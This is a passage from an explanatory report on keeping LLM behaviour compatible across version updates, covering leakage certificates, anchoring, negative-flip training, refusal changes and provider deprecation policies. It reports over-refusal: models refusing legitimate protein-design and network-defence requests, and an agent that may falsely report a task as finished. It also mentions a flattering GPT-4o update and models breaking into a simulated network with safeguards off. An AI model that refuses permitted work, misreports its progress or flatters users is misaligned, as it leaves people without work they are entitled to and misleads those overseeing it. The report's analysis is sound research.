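Usama and Qadir found that, across 256 variants of their updates, leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new versions on inputs outside the scope. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The rank correlation between leakage and this divergence was 0.94, where 1 would mean that ordering the variants by either measure gave the same ranking.

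They also prove why the two are related. Let g be the gap between the old version's probabilities for its first and second choices. The new version can choose a different option only if

KL(old ‖ new) ≥ g²/2.

If the old version gives one option 70% and the other 30%, g is 0.4 and the divergence has to reach 0.08 before the decision can change. If it gives them 51% and 49%, a divergence of 0.0002 is enough. An update that shifts probabilities slightly on every input will therefore change close decisions first. At a clinic, these probably include many of the messages that worry nurses most.

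Common remedies limit something other than this divergence, and in these experiments they did poorly:

- Training for less time or at a lower learning rate still left the policy update leaking at least 12.1% on Qwen and 23.5% on Llama.
- Applying only a quarter of the update reduced leakage to between 4.4% and 7.5%, but the share of science articles filed under business then rose by only 36 to 45 points, instead of 83.
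- Penalizing divergence on the training questions kept the policy change when the penalty was mild, but leaked about 4.5% on Qwen and 7.5% on Llama. A strong penalty brought leakage low enough to certify and removed almost all of the policy change.

The method that worked was to penalize divergence on ordinary traffic. During training, the developer also shows the model unlabeled prompts and adds a penalty when its probabilities differ from the old version's:

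loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL(old ‖ new) on the unlabeled prompts,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Usama and Qadir call this anchoring. Other researchers had used similar penalties, and the new part is using one to earn a certificate. The table gives results with β = 1. The intended change is the gain in accuracy for the medical and legal updates, and the rise in science articles filed under business for the policy update, both in percentage points.

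| Model and update | Leakage, plain | Leakage, anchored | Intended change, plain | Intended change, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | +8.1 | +6.9 |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | +82.7 | +84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | +8.8 | +11.7 |
| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 2.7% | +83.1 | +83.9 |

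Usama and Qadir found that none of the plain LoRA updates earned a certificate at 5%. With the best of the penalty strengths they tried, all six anchored updates did, after 200 to 1,750 unlabeled questions. The certificates also held for newly trained models on 11,951 questions that they had set aside until the end. The evidence is strong for questions of this kind.

Anchoring didn't work in every case. No anchored update to Mistral-7B reliably passed at 5%, and updates that retrained all of a model's weights passed only at a very small learning rate.

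### What a leakage certificate leaves out

The anchoring prompts have to resemble the traffic the developer wants to protect. Usama and Qadir trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen on math problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Leakage was only 3.4% on multiple-choice questions, but the update changed the substance of 36.3% of short written answers to factual questions. Anchoring on multiple-choice prompts reduced the share of changed written answers to 29.4%, and adding written questions to the anchors reduced it to 12.3%. Running the original model in different batches, with no update, changed 5.9%.

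No update was certified for open-ended chat at 5% or even 10%. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 prompts from real conversations and had another AI model judge whether each reply kept the content of the old version's reply. Re-batching the unchanged model altered the content of 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's, because one small rounding difference early in a long reply can lead to different text. The plain updates altered 40% to 51%. Anchoring reduced Qwen's figures to about the level that a tiny random change to the weights would cause. Usama and Qadir didn't compare the judge with human readers, so some of the apparent changes may be the judge's mistakes.

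The clinic could therefore get a certificate for its "urgent" field but not for its drafted replies. It could turn part of each draft into a decision, for example by having a program check whether the draft changes a dose. Usama and Qadir suggest summarizing replies as decisions but haven't tested it.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* examined knowledge editing, a technique for changing specific facts in a model.

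This 2026 paper reports an average of 41 confirmed side effects of such edits on one set of prompts. Tests that score a single token couldn't detect these side effects.

An average can also hide a group of inputs on which an update changed most decisions. Usama and Qadir taught models 400 false facts and used anchoring to limit unintended changes. Overall leakage was 5.3% for Qwen and 7.3% for Llama, but the updates changed about 90% of the decisions on related questions about other people and places. A leakage certificate, like a flip cap, therefore has to cover important groups such as emergencies separately, as Usama and Qadir advise, and this takes more traffic.

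On 720 unsafe prompts, the medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of refusal decisions, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% for re-batching alone, and anchoring made no measurable difference. These changes are small, but a provider that promises to preserve refusals would need to include unsafe prompts in both the anchors and the audit.

### Training against negative flips

Researchers were training models to be compatible with their predecessors before anyone measured leakage, usually by trying to reduce negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* introduced this approach for image classifiers. It began with the observation that two copies of the same network, trained on the same data from different random initial weights, were both 78.3% accurate but disagreed on 10.4% of images.

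Focal distillation reduces negative flips, which are images that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. It adds a penalty when the new model's outputs differ from the old model's, with extra weight on images that the old model got right. When the two models had the same design, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images and barely changed the error rate. When the penalty covered only the images that the old model got right, flips fell only to 5.25%, so the larger reduction also depended on matching the old model on images it got wrong.

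*MUSCLE* applied a similar idea to language models whose base model changes. Companies often adapt a general model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of added weights like those in LoRA. When a new base model comes out, they have to train a new adapter, and some answers that used to be right become wrong. MUSCLE continues training the new adapter on the same task data, pulling it toward the new model as it was before this extra training when it predicts the next token correctly, and toward the old model when it doesn't.

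| Update and task | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips, MUSCLE | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, sentence completion | 10.27% | 6.10% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, sentence completion | 3.09% | 3.33% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, school math | 5.88% | 4.17% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, school math | 2.01% | 1.97% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

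The 40% reduction in the first row is the best result. Some of it probably comes from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to flip. The method did little when the new base model was much better than the old one. In the last row, where the old model solved only 3.4% of the math problems, imitating it made the new model worse.

MUSCLE needs both models' full probabilities for each token and a way to train the new model. Integrators usually don't have these for a hosted model. The provider does, but it doesn't know the clinic's task.

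A simpler method mixes the weights of the two versions. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, trained the new model starting from the old one and then calculated

mixed weights = a × old weights + (1 − a) × new weights,

where a larger a keeps the model closer to the old version. On three text classification datasets, this produced up to three times fewer negative flips while keeping the new model's accuracy. Usama and Qadir's experiment with a quarter of the update is the same kind of mixing, and there it cost about half of the policy change. The two results are compatible. Schumann and colleagues mostly added more examples or categories to a small classifier, so the old and new models largely agreed about what was right, while the policy update reversed an old answer on purpose.

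### Guarantees that hold for any update

All of these methods produce an update first and measure it afterwards. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to guarantee a property before anyone knows what the update will be. They call an update procedure δ-safe if, for every possible new training dataset D′,

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here θ is the model's current weights, and M(θ, D′) is the change the procedure makes after training on the new data D′. The function φ scores the updated model on an input x with correct answer y, and lower scores are better. In the experiments, φ is the error rate on the original task, so the definition requires that error rate to stay below δ for any D′, including data chosen by an attacker.

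The method looks for a safe region around the current weights:

1. Give each weight a range, so that all the ranges together form a box that contains the current model.
2. Calculate the worst error rate that any model in the box could have on a set of test examples. A technique called interval bound propagation does this by passing ranges of numbers through the network, layer by layer, in place of single numbers.
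3. Make the box as large as possible while the worst error rate stays below the limit.
4. Train the update in any way, and then move each weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

Every model in the box meets the limit, so the updated model does too and doesn't need to be retested against it. The limit resembles the absolute floor discussed earlier.

The test examples are only a sample, so the guarantee needs a margin. For 95% confidence with N examples, the worst error rate in the box must be at least √(ln 20 / 2N) below the limit. For the clinic's 1,000 emergencies, the margin is 3.9 points. Its old version catches 98%, so the highest catch rate the method could guarantee is about 94%, even if the box contained only the old version.

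The experiments were small. One used a network with two small convolutional layers that learned handwritten digits, two digits at a time. Another used an image classifier, ResNet18, and changed only its last layer after the first task. For language, the researchers trained a single layer on frozen embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a larger model produces from text. They trained the layer to detect hate speech in one dataset, calculated a box, and updated the layer on five other datasets. The method gave useful lower limits on the original accuracy, and accuracy on the new data was often close to that of a standard method without guarantees.

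Interval bounds become looser as a network gets deeper and wider, because the calculation assumes every weight can take its worst value at once. In a deep network, the early layers may have almost no room to change. The box of allowed weights can also exclude changes the developer needs. In one digit experiment, a box built without any knowledge of the next task allowed only 20% accuracy on it. Using a little data from that task to choose which weights to free raised accuracy to 73%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the framework can accommodate arbitrarily large models in principle, but none of their experiments updated all the weights of a language model. For now, a provider couldn't use it to make a promise about a model like Claude or Gemini.

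### What compatibility costs

Training for compatibility gives up some improvement. One experiment in *Positive-Congruent Training* replaced an image classifier with a larger one trained on more data. Without focal distillation, the error rate fell from about 35% to 23.8%, and the negative flip rate was 3.56%. With it, the error rate fell only to 27.9%, but the negative flip rate was 2.44%. Focal distillation thus added about four points of total error and avoided about one point of new errors. This could be a good trade if other parts of the system have adapted to the old mistakes, like the clinic's receptionist who checks messages about eyes, but a bad one otherwise.

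Anchoring gave up less of the intended improvement. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, the plain update raised Qwen's score by 2.8 points, and the anchored updates raised it by 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring also removes improvements outside the scope, such as the 1.1 points that Qwen's medical update gained on other subjects.

A more serious problem is that these methods also preserve bad behavior. The anchoring penalty applies whenever the new version departs from the old one, whether or not the old one was right. If the old triage model tends to miss heart attacks in women, who report nausea or fatigue more often than men do, anchoring on past traffic would train the new model to keep missing them. *MUSCLE* identifies the transfer of old biases as a risk but doesn't test for it. A developer can include a flaw in the declared scope only if someone has found it. For safety-relevant behavior,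 a provider would probably want to check the old version's decisions before using them as anchors.

Declared scopes also suit small updates better than major releases. Usama and Qadir built every update from the old version's weights, with at most a few thousand examples for a single task, and they say that their results don't cover large-scale training on many tasks. A provider that trains a new model from scratch intends to change nearly everything, so an accurate scope would cover most of the traffic and guarantee very little. Mixing weights also fails, because the two sets of weights don't correspond, and there is no reason to expect a new model to fall within a box around the old one. *MUSCLE* can handle a new base model, but not one with a different tokenizer, which rules out even an update from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

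An integrator could instead keep both versions and send the riskiest requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this on five real updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new versions were 4 to 20 points more accurate on average, but each failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved, out of 164 in one programming benchmark.

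Sheng and Lu tried to predict such flips from signals such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two models' probabilities. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while differences between the models more often helped with code and harder math. No signal was best for every update. They then sent the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. In the cases they describe, this gave a clear net gain only once, when it raised accuracy on the 164 programming problems by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In the other cases, the old model's own mistakes roughly canceled the flips it repaired. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a real integrator would probably do worse.

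With this approach, the clinic would have to pay for two models until the provider retired the old one, and find a signal that works without access to either model's internals.

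## When a safer or more capable model is not a substitute

Non-inferiority tests and leakage certificates check whether a new version does worse or changes something it shouldn't. But a provider can also break a downstream system by making its model safer or more capable.

### Refusals as stronger preconditions

A model that starts refusing a kind of request accepts fewer calls than before. Under Liskov and Wing's rules, its precondition has become stronger, so it isn't a substitute for the earlier version, even if the refusals protect people.

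The clinic's contract avoids this problem by listing refusal as a permitted exception. But a useful contract also has to limit how often the model refuses messages it should answer, and someone has to measure that rate for each version.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did this for three successive versions of Claude Opus in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three variants with different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin or protein from the most tightly controlled organisms. They sent each of the 141 prompts to each version five times.

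| Share of answers that were refusals | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human protein | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Protein from a dangerous pathogen | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Toxin or most tightly controlled organism | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts, going by the majority of the five answers to each. Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, 21 of which concerned ordinary human proteins. A program that chains several design steps stops at the first refusal, so a research tool that ran on Opus 4.6 could easily have failed on 4.7.

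The stricter behavior may still have had a purpose. The prompts are framed as legitimate research, and a wider filter might catch disguised requests that the benchmark doesn't contain. Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals to Anthropic's service as a whole, which may include filters around the model, because 99.8% of them had the same stated reason. The integrator gets a refusal whatever its purpose, and whether it comes from the model or a filter.

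Other updates have reduced refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models judged whether texts were offensive, much as a moderation filter does, while playing an assigned persona. A Llama 2 model refused 87% of the time, a Llama 3 model refused 23% of the time, and later Llama 3 models almost never refused. But Google's Gemma 2 models refused far more often than the first Gemma models.

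*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behavior varies less within a model family than between families. For example, over-refusal rose only from 6.62% in Llama 2 7B to 8.61% in Llama 3.1 8B. This is somewhat reassuring for integrators who stay with one provider, but the jump at Opus 4.7 also happened within a family.

An update can also improve a model's refusals in one respect and worsen them in another. Anthropic reports that, on coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

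A model's refusals can also change while its name stays the same. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to copy out Wikipedia text on 421 topics. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all of them, as OpenAI had said it would. But in August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had not announced either change.

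### Systems that do safety work

Refusals are especially harmful in systems built to handle dangerous material. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from student teams defending live computer networks in a US competition. All the requests were legitimate, but three models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analyzing malware and 43.8% for system hardening (making a machine harder to break into).

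The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team", but only 11.6% of the rest. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an automated agent may leave the machine exposed and report that it has finished. The models date from 2024, and the refusal counts include vague answers, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current models.

The damage also depends on what the surrounding code does with a refusal. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used a second model to find and remove the refusals that models sometimes returned when asked to edit posts containing hate speech. Without such a check, a moderation system that looks for the word "toxic" in the model's reply might publish an abusive comment because the model refused to answer.

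The clinic could have the same problem. If a new version declines to discuss a message about an overdose, its reply may lack the "urgent" field that the clinic's code needs to page the nurse. The more cautious model would then put the patient in more danger. The clinic can prevent this by paging a nurse whenever the model refuses.

Some systems depend on a model's refusals. A tool that rates how reliable a claim is works better if its model won't put a number on racist pseudo-science. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found such refusals in two model families. One model refused in all fifteen runs through one interface, but the same version returned a score of 25 through the API. In both families the refusals decayed within one version cycle. A version that stops refusing passes the precondition rule, because it accepts everything the old version accepted and more, but an integrator who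 relied on the refusals loses a safeguard.

### From refusals to safe completions

With GPT-5, OpenAI changed how its model handles requests that fall between a full answer and a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with the earlier approach using a request about pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. When a user asked in technical language for an electrical setup to ignite it from a distance, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full specifications. When the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused, though the request sought the same information. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's intent, which the technical wording didn't reveal.

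OpenAI trained GPT-5 to focus on whether its own answer is safe. During reinforcement learning, graders scored the safety and the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and the reward was

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A clearly dangerous answer received no reward, however helpful it was, but a refusal could receive a good reward if it gave a reason and offered useful alternatives. When asked the technical question about pyrogen, GPT-5 withholds the specifications and refers the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

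Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5's answers were safe more often, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI ran these tests itself, mostly with an AI grader, but human reviewers who didn't know which model had written which answer also rated GPT-5 safer and more helpful.

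The change improved safety but broke substitutability. A company that plans licensed fireworks displays no longer gets an answer that o3 gave. OpenAI's new policy also allows general overviews of some subjects that its models used to refuse, such as the tactics of car thieves, so an integrator who relied on those refusals now gets answers instead. Code that detects refusals by looking for a short apology will miss replies that withhold one part and help with the rest. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 leading models gave hedged, partial answers to the study's most dangerous prompts, which a yes-or-no measure of refusal can't detect.

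### New abilities as extra methods

A more capable version can cause trouble even if it refuses nothing. Its new abilities resemble the extra methods that Liskov and Wing consider, such as the stack's `swap_top`, which matter only when something else has access to the same object.

Models in applications are nearly always shared in this way. The clinic's code was written for the old version's abilities, but patients write to the same model in the same conversation, and any of them may ask for something that only the new version can do. A model that works as an agent may also use a new ability without being asked.

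Suppose the clinic's contract covers only messages in English. The old version answers a French message by asking the patient to write in English. A program checks each draft for changed doses, but it recognizes only English instructions. The new version replies in French, so the program can't catch a changed dose in those replies. The new version still meets every guarantee about English messages, and contract refinement allows any behavior on French ones. The old version's inability to help French-speaking patients had protected them from unchecked dose changes, but the clinic never wrote that protection into the contract.

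The clinic could add a written constraint, such as "the assistant drafts replies only in English", but it would have to think of every inability its system depends on, including some it has never had a reason to notice.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models' cyber safeguards were disabled for the tests. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), there was also no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An integrator who considered a network secure because GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't break into it would have to reconsider before switching to GPT-6, or rely on the safeguards that were disabled in these tests.

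Greater capability can also lead to more refusals. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of its increased cyber capabilities, and says its filters will still block some harmless uses. The filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. An integrator who moves from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 therefore gets a stricter filter along with a more capable model.

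### Justified breaking changes

A provider that discovers harmful behavior in a model ought to remove it, even if this breaks a customer's system. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, some integrators may have built products that relied on the flattery, but that was no reason to keep it. The same applies to jailbreaks that worked on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and mostly failed on the June version.

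Software companies sometimes break compatibility to fix a security flaw. In October 2014, researchers at Google published an attack on SSL 3.0, an old method of encrypting web connections. Mozilla and Google then switched off SSL 3.0 in their browsers, and websites that supported nothing newer stopped loading. The break was justified because the attack could also reach people on up-to-date websites, by forcing their connections back to the old method.

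A provider that retrains a model or widens a filter can't limit the change nearly as precisely as a patch usually does, as the 21 newly refused prompts about ordinary human proteins suggest. The justification for blocking harmful requests extends to harmless ones only if the provider couldn't have separated the two, and the provider should have to show that it tried.

The second difference is that integrators can usually postpone a patch and take the risk themselves, but they can't keep a hosted model that the provider has withdrawn. Providers are right to prevent this when the danger is to other people, because if a fireworks planner could keep the old o3, so could someone building a bomb.

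The planner should not necessarily bear the whole burden. The provider released the harmful behavior, earned money from it, and knows best what it changed. It should at least tell integrators which kinds of request are affected, publish how many harmless requests the new version refuses, and offer verified professionals a way to regain access. It may have to do this after the change, since a detailed advance warning would tell attackers what to try while it still works. Integrators should be responsible for handling refusals safely in their own code, because only they know what happens next in their systems. Neither the provider nor the integrators owe anything to people who relied on the harm itself.

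### "No worse on the listed harms"

A one-sided promise, such as a limit on how often a list of harms may occur, seems to let a safer model count as a substitute, because the provider can remove harmful behavior without breaking the promise.

But the promise doesn't limit refusals, so a model that refused everything would satisfy it for every kind of harmful answer. Opus 4.7 was no worse than Opus 4.6 on the most dangerous protein prompts, but it refused more than twice as many of the harmless ones. The list of harms therefore has to include wrongful refusals. The promise also doesn't cover inabilities that a downstream system relies on, because an integrator can't expect a provider to list "the model learns French" as a harm.

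Where the provider measures the harms also matters. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. A promise about claude.ai could then be roughly true, but the clinic writes its own system prompt, so it would need to make its own correction.

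### When more escalation is less safe

Even a complete list relies on each item having one safe direction. Escalation by the triage assistant may not have one. Having a nurse read a message doesn't harm the patient who sent it, but nurses have limited time, so escalating more messages can make other patients wait longer.

The clinic receives 400 routine messages and 21 emergencies a day. A nurse who spends five minutes on each page can handle 96 pages in an eight-hour shift. The old version flags 98% of emergencies and 5% of routine messages. A more cautious version flags 99.5% of emergencies and 30% of routine messages.

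| Per day | Old version | More cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 41 | 141 |
| Nursing time needed | 3.4 hours | 11.7 hours |
| Emergencies that no nurse reads that day, one nurse | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Emergencies that no nurse reads that day, two nurses | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If one nurse reads pages in the order they arrive, about a third go unread, including real emergencies. With two nurses, the cautious version is better. A nurse who skimmed all the messages first would do better than these figures, but would still lose time to false alarms. One nurse could get through every page in a shift only if no more than about 19% of routine messages triggered false alarms.

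The same update is therefore safer for one clinic and more dangerous for another, and the provider doesn't know how many nurses each employs. A version that refuses more could also overwhelm a clinic that correctly pages a nurse after every refusal.

For some behaviors, a change in one direction is safer for every downstream system. Giving strangers better bomb-making instructions, for example, makes no system safer. Providers can promise that an update will not increase harms like this, where the answer itself is dangerous. For escalation, a provider would do better to report the share of emergencies caught and the share of false alarms separately, so that each clinic can weigh them for itself.

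### Separate promises

A provider could reply that it can make separate promises about refusals, permitted actions and upper limits on capability instead of putting everything into one relation.

The promise about refusals would set a minimum refusal rate on a harmful slice and a maximum on a harmless one, and non-inferiority tests could support both. It would also have to name the conditions it covers, including the system prompt and the kind of account. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of their prompts, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for those of other companies. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the newer Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk get a stricter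 boundary, so two integrators could get different refusals from the same model.

The maximum could also stop a provider from responding to a new jailbreak. An emergency exception would solve this, but a vague one would let the provider ignore the promise whenever it liked. The exception could require the provider to name the affected category and publish how much refusals of harmless requests rose.

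Providers already make statements about permitted actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5's safeguards allow users at all access levels to look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same work on compiled programs. Integrators can rely on a statement like this and will notice if the provider withdraws it for a later version. Unstated permissions are less reliable. In Weidener and colleagues' study, Anthropic's models refused only 35% of requests to write analysis scripts about dangerous pathogens, but refused every other kind of task involving those pathogens. Two of the prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused were such scripting requests.

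The reply fails for upper limits on capability. A failed test shows only that the provider's testers couldn't get the model to succeed, and a better prompt or set of tools might. Providers also sell new versions by advertising their new capabilities, so they have little reason to promise that a version won't do more than the last. A provider could promise that its filters will block a certain use, but that is a promise about refusals and needs the same conditions as any other.

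Integrators therefore shouldn't rely on a model's limitations as safeguards. The clinic needs a few lines of code that send every non-English message to a nurse, whatever languages the model can read.

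## What providers promise and what regulators accept

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules on how long a model version will stay available, but none promises that the next version will behave like the last one.

### Written commitments

The table compares their policies for models sold directly to developers. The last row shows, for one recent retirement from each company, how many days integrators can run both the old version and the replacement the company now recommends.

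| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a fixed name guarantees | A pinned version | The same weights and configuration for as long as the name works | Stable models "usually don't change" |
| Minimum notice before retirement | Six months, or three for specialized versions and as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days | Two weeks for previews |
| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Fail for some models, go to a newer model for others |
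| Names that move | `chat-latest` | Short names of models older than the 4.6 generation | `latest` names, after two weeks' notice |
| Overlap in a recent case | 114 days (GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Luna) | 63 days (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.5) | 36 days (Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash) |

Anthropic makes the most precise promise about a fixed model name. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. But it may change the software around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and it warns that these changes occasionally cause differences in behavior that it considers minor.

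OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to expect behavior to change between snapshots, and advises them to pin a version and run their own evaluations. OpenAI has also described pinned versions as a way to keep performance and behavior consistent, which a developer in the forum thread *Model comparison pages* calls "a blatant mistruth" without giving data. Better evidence is mixed. Facchini found a modest shift behind one pinned name, while Chauvin and colleagues found none in 19 OpenAI services. OpenAI does sometimes change what a fixed name returns. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images, but kept their names the same. It announced the fix in its *Changelog*, which advises developers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

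Google promises the least. On October 8, 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for 56 days, and began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced both changes in the same changelog entry. Under the policy Google published in July, developers who use a `latest` name get two weeks' notice by email before the model behind it changes, so they seem to get more warning than developers who use a fixed name. Google says that on its cloud platform, requests to a retired model typically return an error instead of being redirected.

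Integrators don't always get the published notice period. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its list of retirements doesn't include a reason. Retiring GPT-4.1 will also end Facchini's yearly comparison, which depends on that model's snapshot. Developers on OpenAI's community forum have protested the short notice, and one asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there is "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

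Anthropic has shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model. A 2024 version of its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months for most models, while the current *Model deprecations* promises 60 days. The last model to get six months or more was Claude Opus 3, whose retirement Anthropic announced in June 2025. Anthropic still sets an earliest retirement date a year after launch, so Opus 5.5 should last until at least September 22, 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date in October, so Anthropic could now retire it with 60 days' notice.

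A long notice period also doesn't guarantee much time to test the replacement. OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement on June 11, six months ahead. But GPT-6.1 Sol, the replacement it now recommends, came out on September 29, only 73 days before the December 11 shutdown, so integrators had less than half the notice period to compare it with GPT-5.

An integrator that buys a model through a cloud platform may get different retirement dates. DigitalOcean, which resells models from several companies, emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, removes the model from its control panel a week later, and then returns an error for every request. It may adjust this schedule to match Anthropic's or OpenAI's. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft promises at least 60 days' notice, about a third of what OpenAI promises its direct customers. A developer in the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement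 date* found a retirement date of October 20 on Google's cloud platform but none for the same model on the Gemini API.

### Comparisons with the previous version

System cards and release posts are the closest providers come to saying what behavior a new version preserves. Anthropic's recent ones report improvements and some regressions, such as Opus 5's overly detailed harm-reduction answers. But the provider is measuring one release on its own prompts, and it doesn't commit to repeating the tests for the next release or to holding back a version that does worse.

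Release notes for developers mostly cover the interface. In its entry for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that the model doesn't accept custom temperature settings or return log probabilities. The lack of log probabilities also rules out the cheap monitoring method that relies on them. OpenAI updated `chat-latest` in August, October and November 2026 with nearly identical announcements. In each, it recommended other models for production use and didn't describe how the answers had changed.

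tianpan.co's *Your Model Update Is a Breaking Change* proposes a "behavioral changelog" with before-and-after figures for refusals by topic, answer length, compliance with formats, and negative flips. It would also list what hasn't changed. This would help the clinic decide where to look first. It couldn't tell the clinic whether a new version still flags heart attacks with the clinic's own prompt.

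### How integrators manage without a promise

Most careful integrators pin a model version, maintain regression tests, run the old and new versions side by side, and keep the ability to roll back.

GitLab's *Model Migration Process* describes how the company, which sells a platform for software developers, moves its AI features to a new model. A central team sets up the model and checks that it works with GitLab's systems. The team behind each feature then adjusts its prompts, runs evaluations, and puts the new model behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a change on for chosen users. The team turns the flag on for a small percentage of users first, watches the results, and turns it off if something goes wrong. When the new model is stable, the team deletes the flag.

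GitLab allows one to two weeks for a simple update within one provider's range, and one to two months for a major version with breaking changes. It aims to finish two to four weeks before the provider's cutoff. With Anthropic's 60 days' notice, this leaves 32 to 46 days, which is plenty for a simple update but may be too little for a major one. GitLab also tells its own customers that it may update models with notice only in its documentation, so anyone who builds on GitLab's AI features has the same problem.

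*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhiyin Zhou, 2026) describes a more formal procedure, developed during work on an assistant for a clinical research platform. The company runs a frozen regression suite, a small, fixed set of important cases and past failures, whenever the model version, the prompts, or the documents the assistant searches change. The tests check for broken constraints, such as a weaker refusal or a new factual error, and not for harmless changes in wording. For high-risk features, Zhou recommends a shadow deployment, in which the new version handles real traffic but nobody acts on its output. The company records each decision to accept an update or roll it back.

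Zhou acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework across several organizations, and that its assumption of control over the model may not hold when the model is hosted. The framework also sets no thresholds, which is a serious gap because a team without a tolerance can easily fall back on the no-detected-harm rule.

All four practices depend on the old version:

| Practice | What the integrator loses when the provider retires the old version |
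|---|---|
| Pinning a version | The name returns an error or another model's answers |
| Regression suite | The suite still tests the new version, but nobody can find out how the old one would have answered a newly added case or a revised prompt |
| Running both versions | The comparison ends, and so does any chance to measure the old version's self-disagreement |
| A way back | Turning off the flag sends requests to a model that no longer exists |

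GitLab can therefore undo a completed migration only during its margin of two to four weeks. Before the cutoff, the clinic should run the old version several times on as many past messages as it can afford, at every effort level it might use, and save the answers. It should also keep the tests on its own computers. OpenAI recommends running evaluations before switching models, but it scheduled its own evaluation tool to shut down on November 30, 2026 and told customers to move to Promptfoo.

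### The FDA's change control plans

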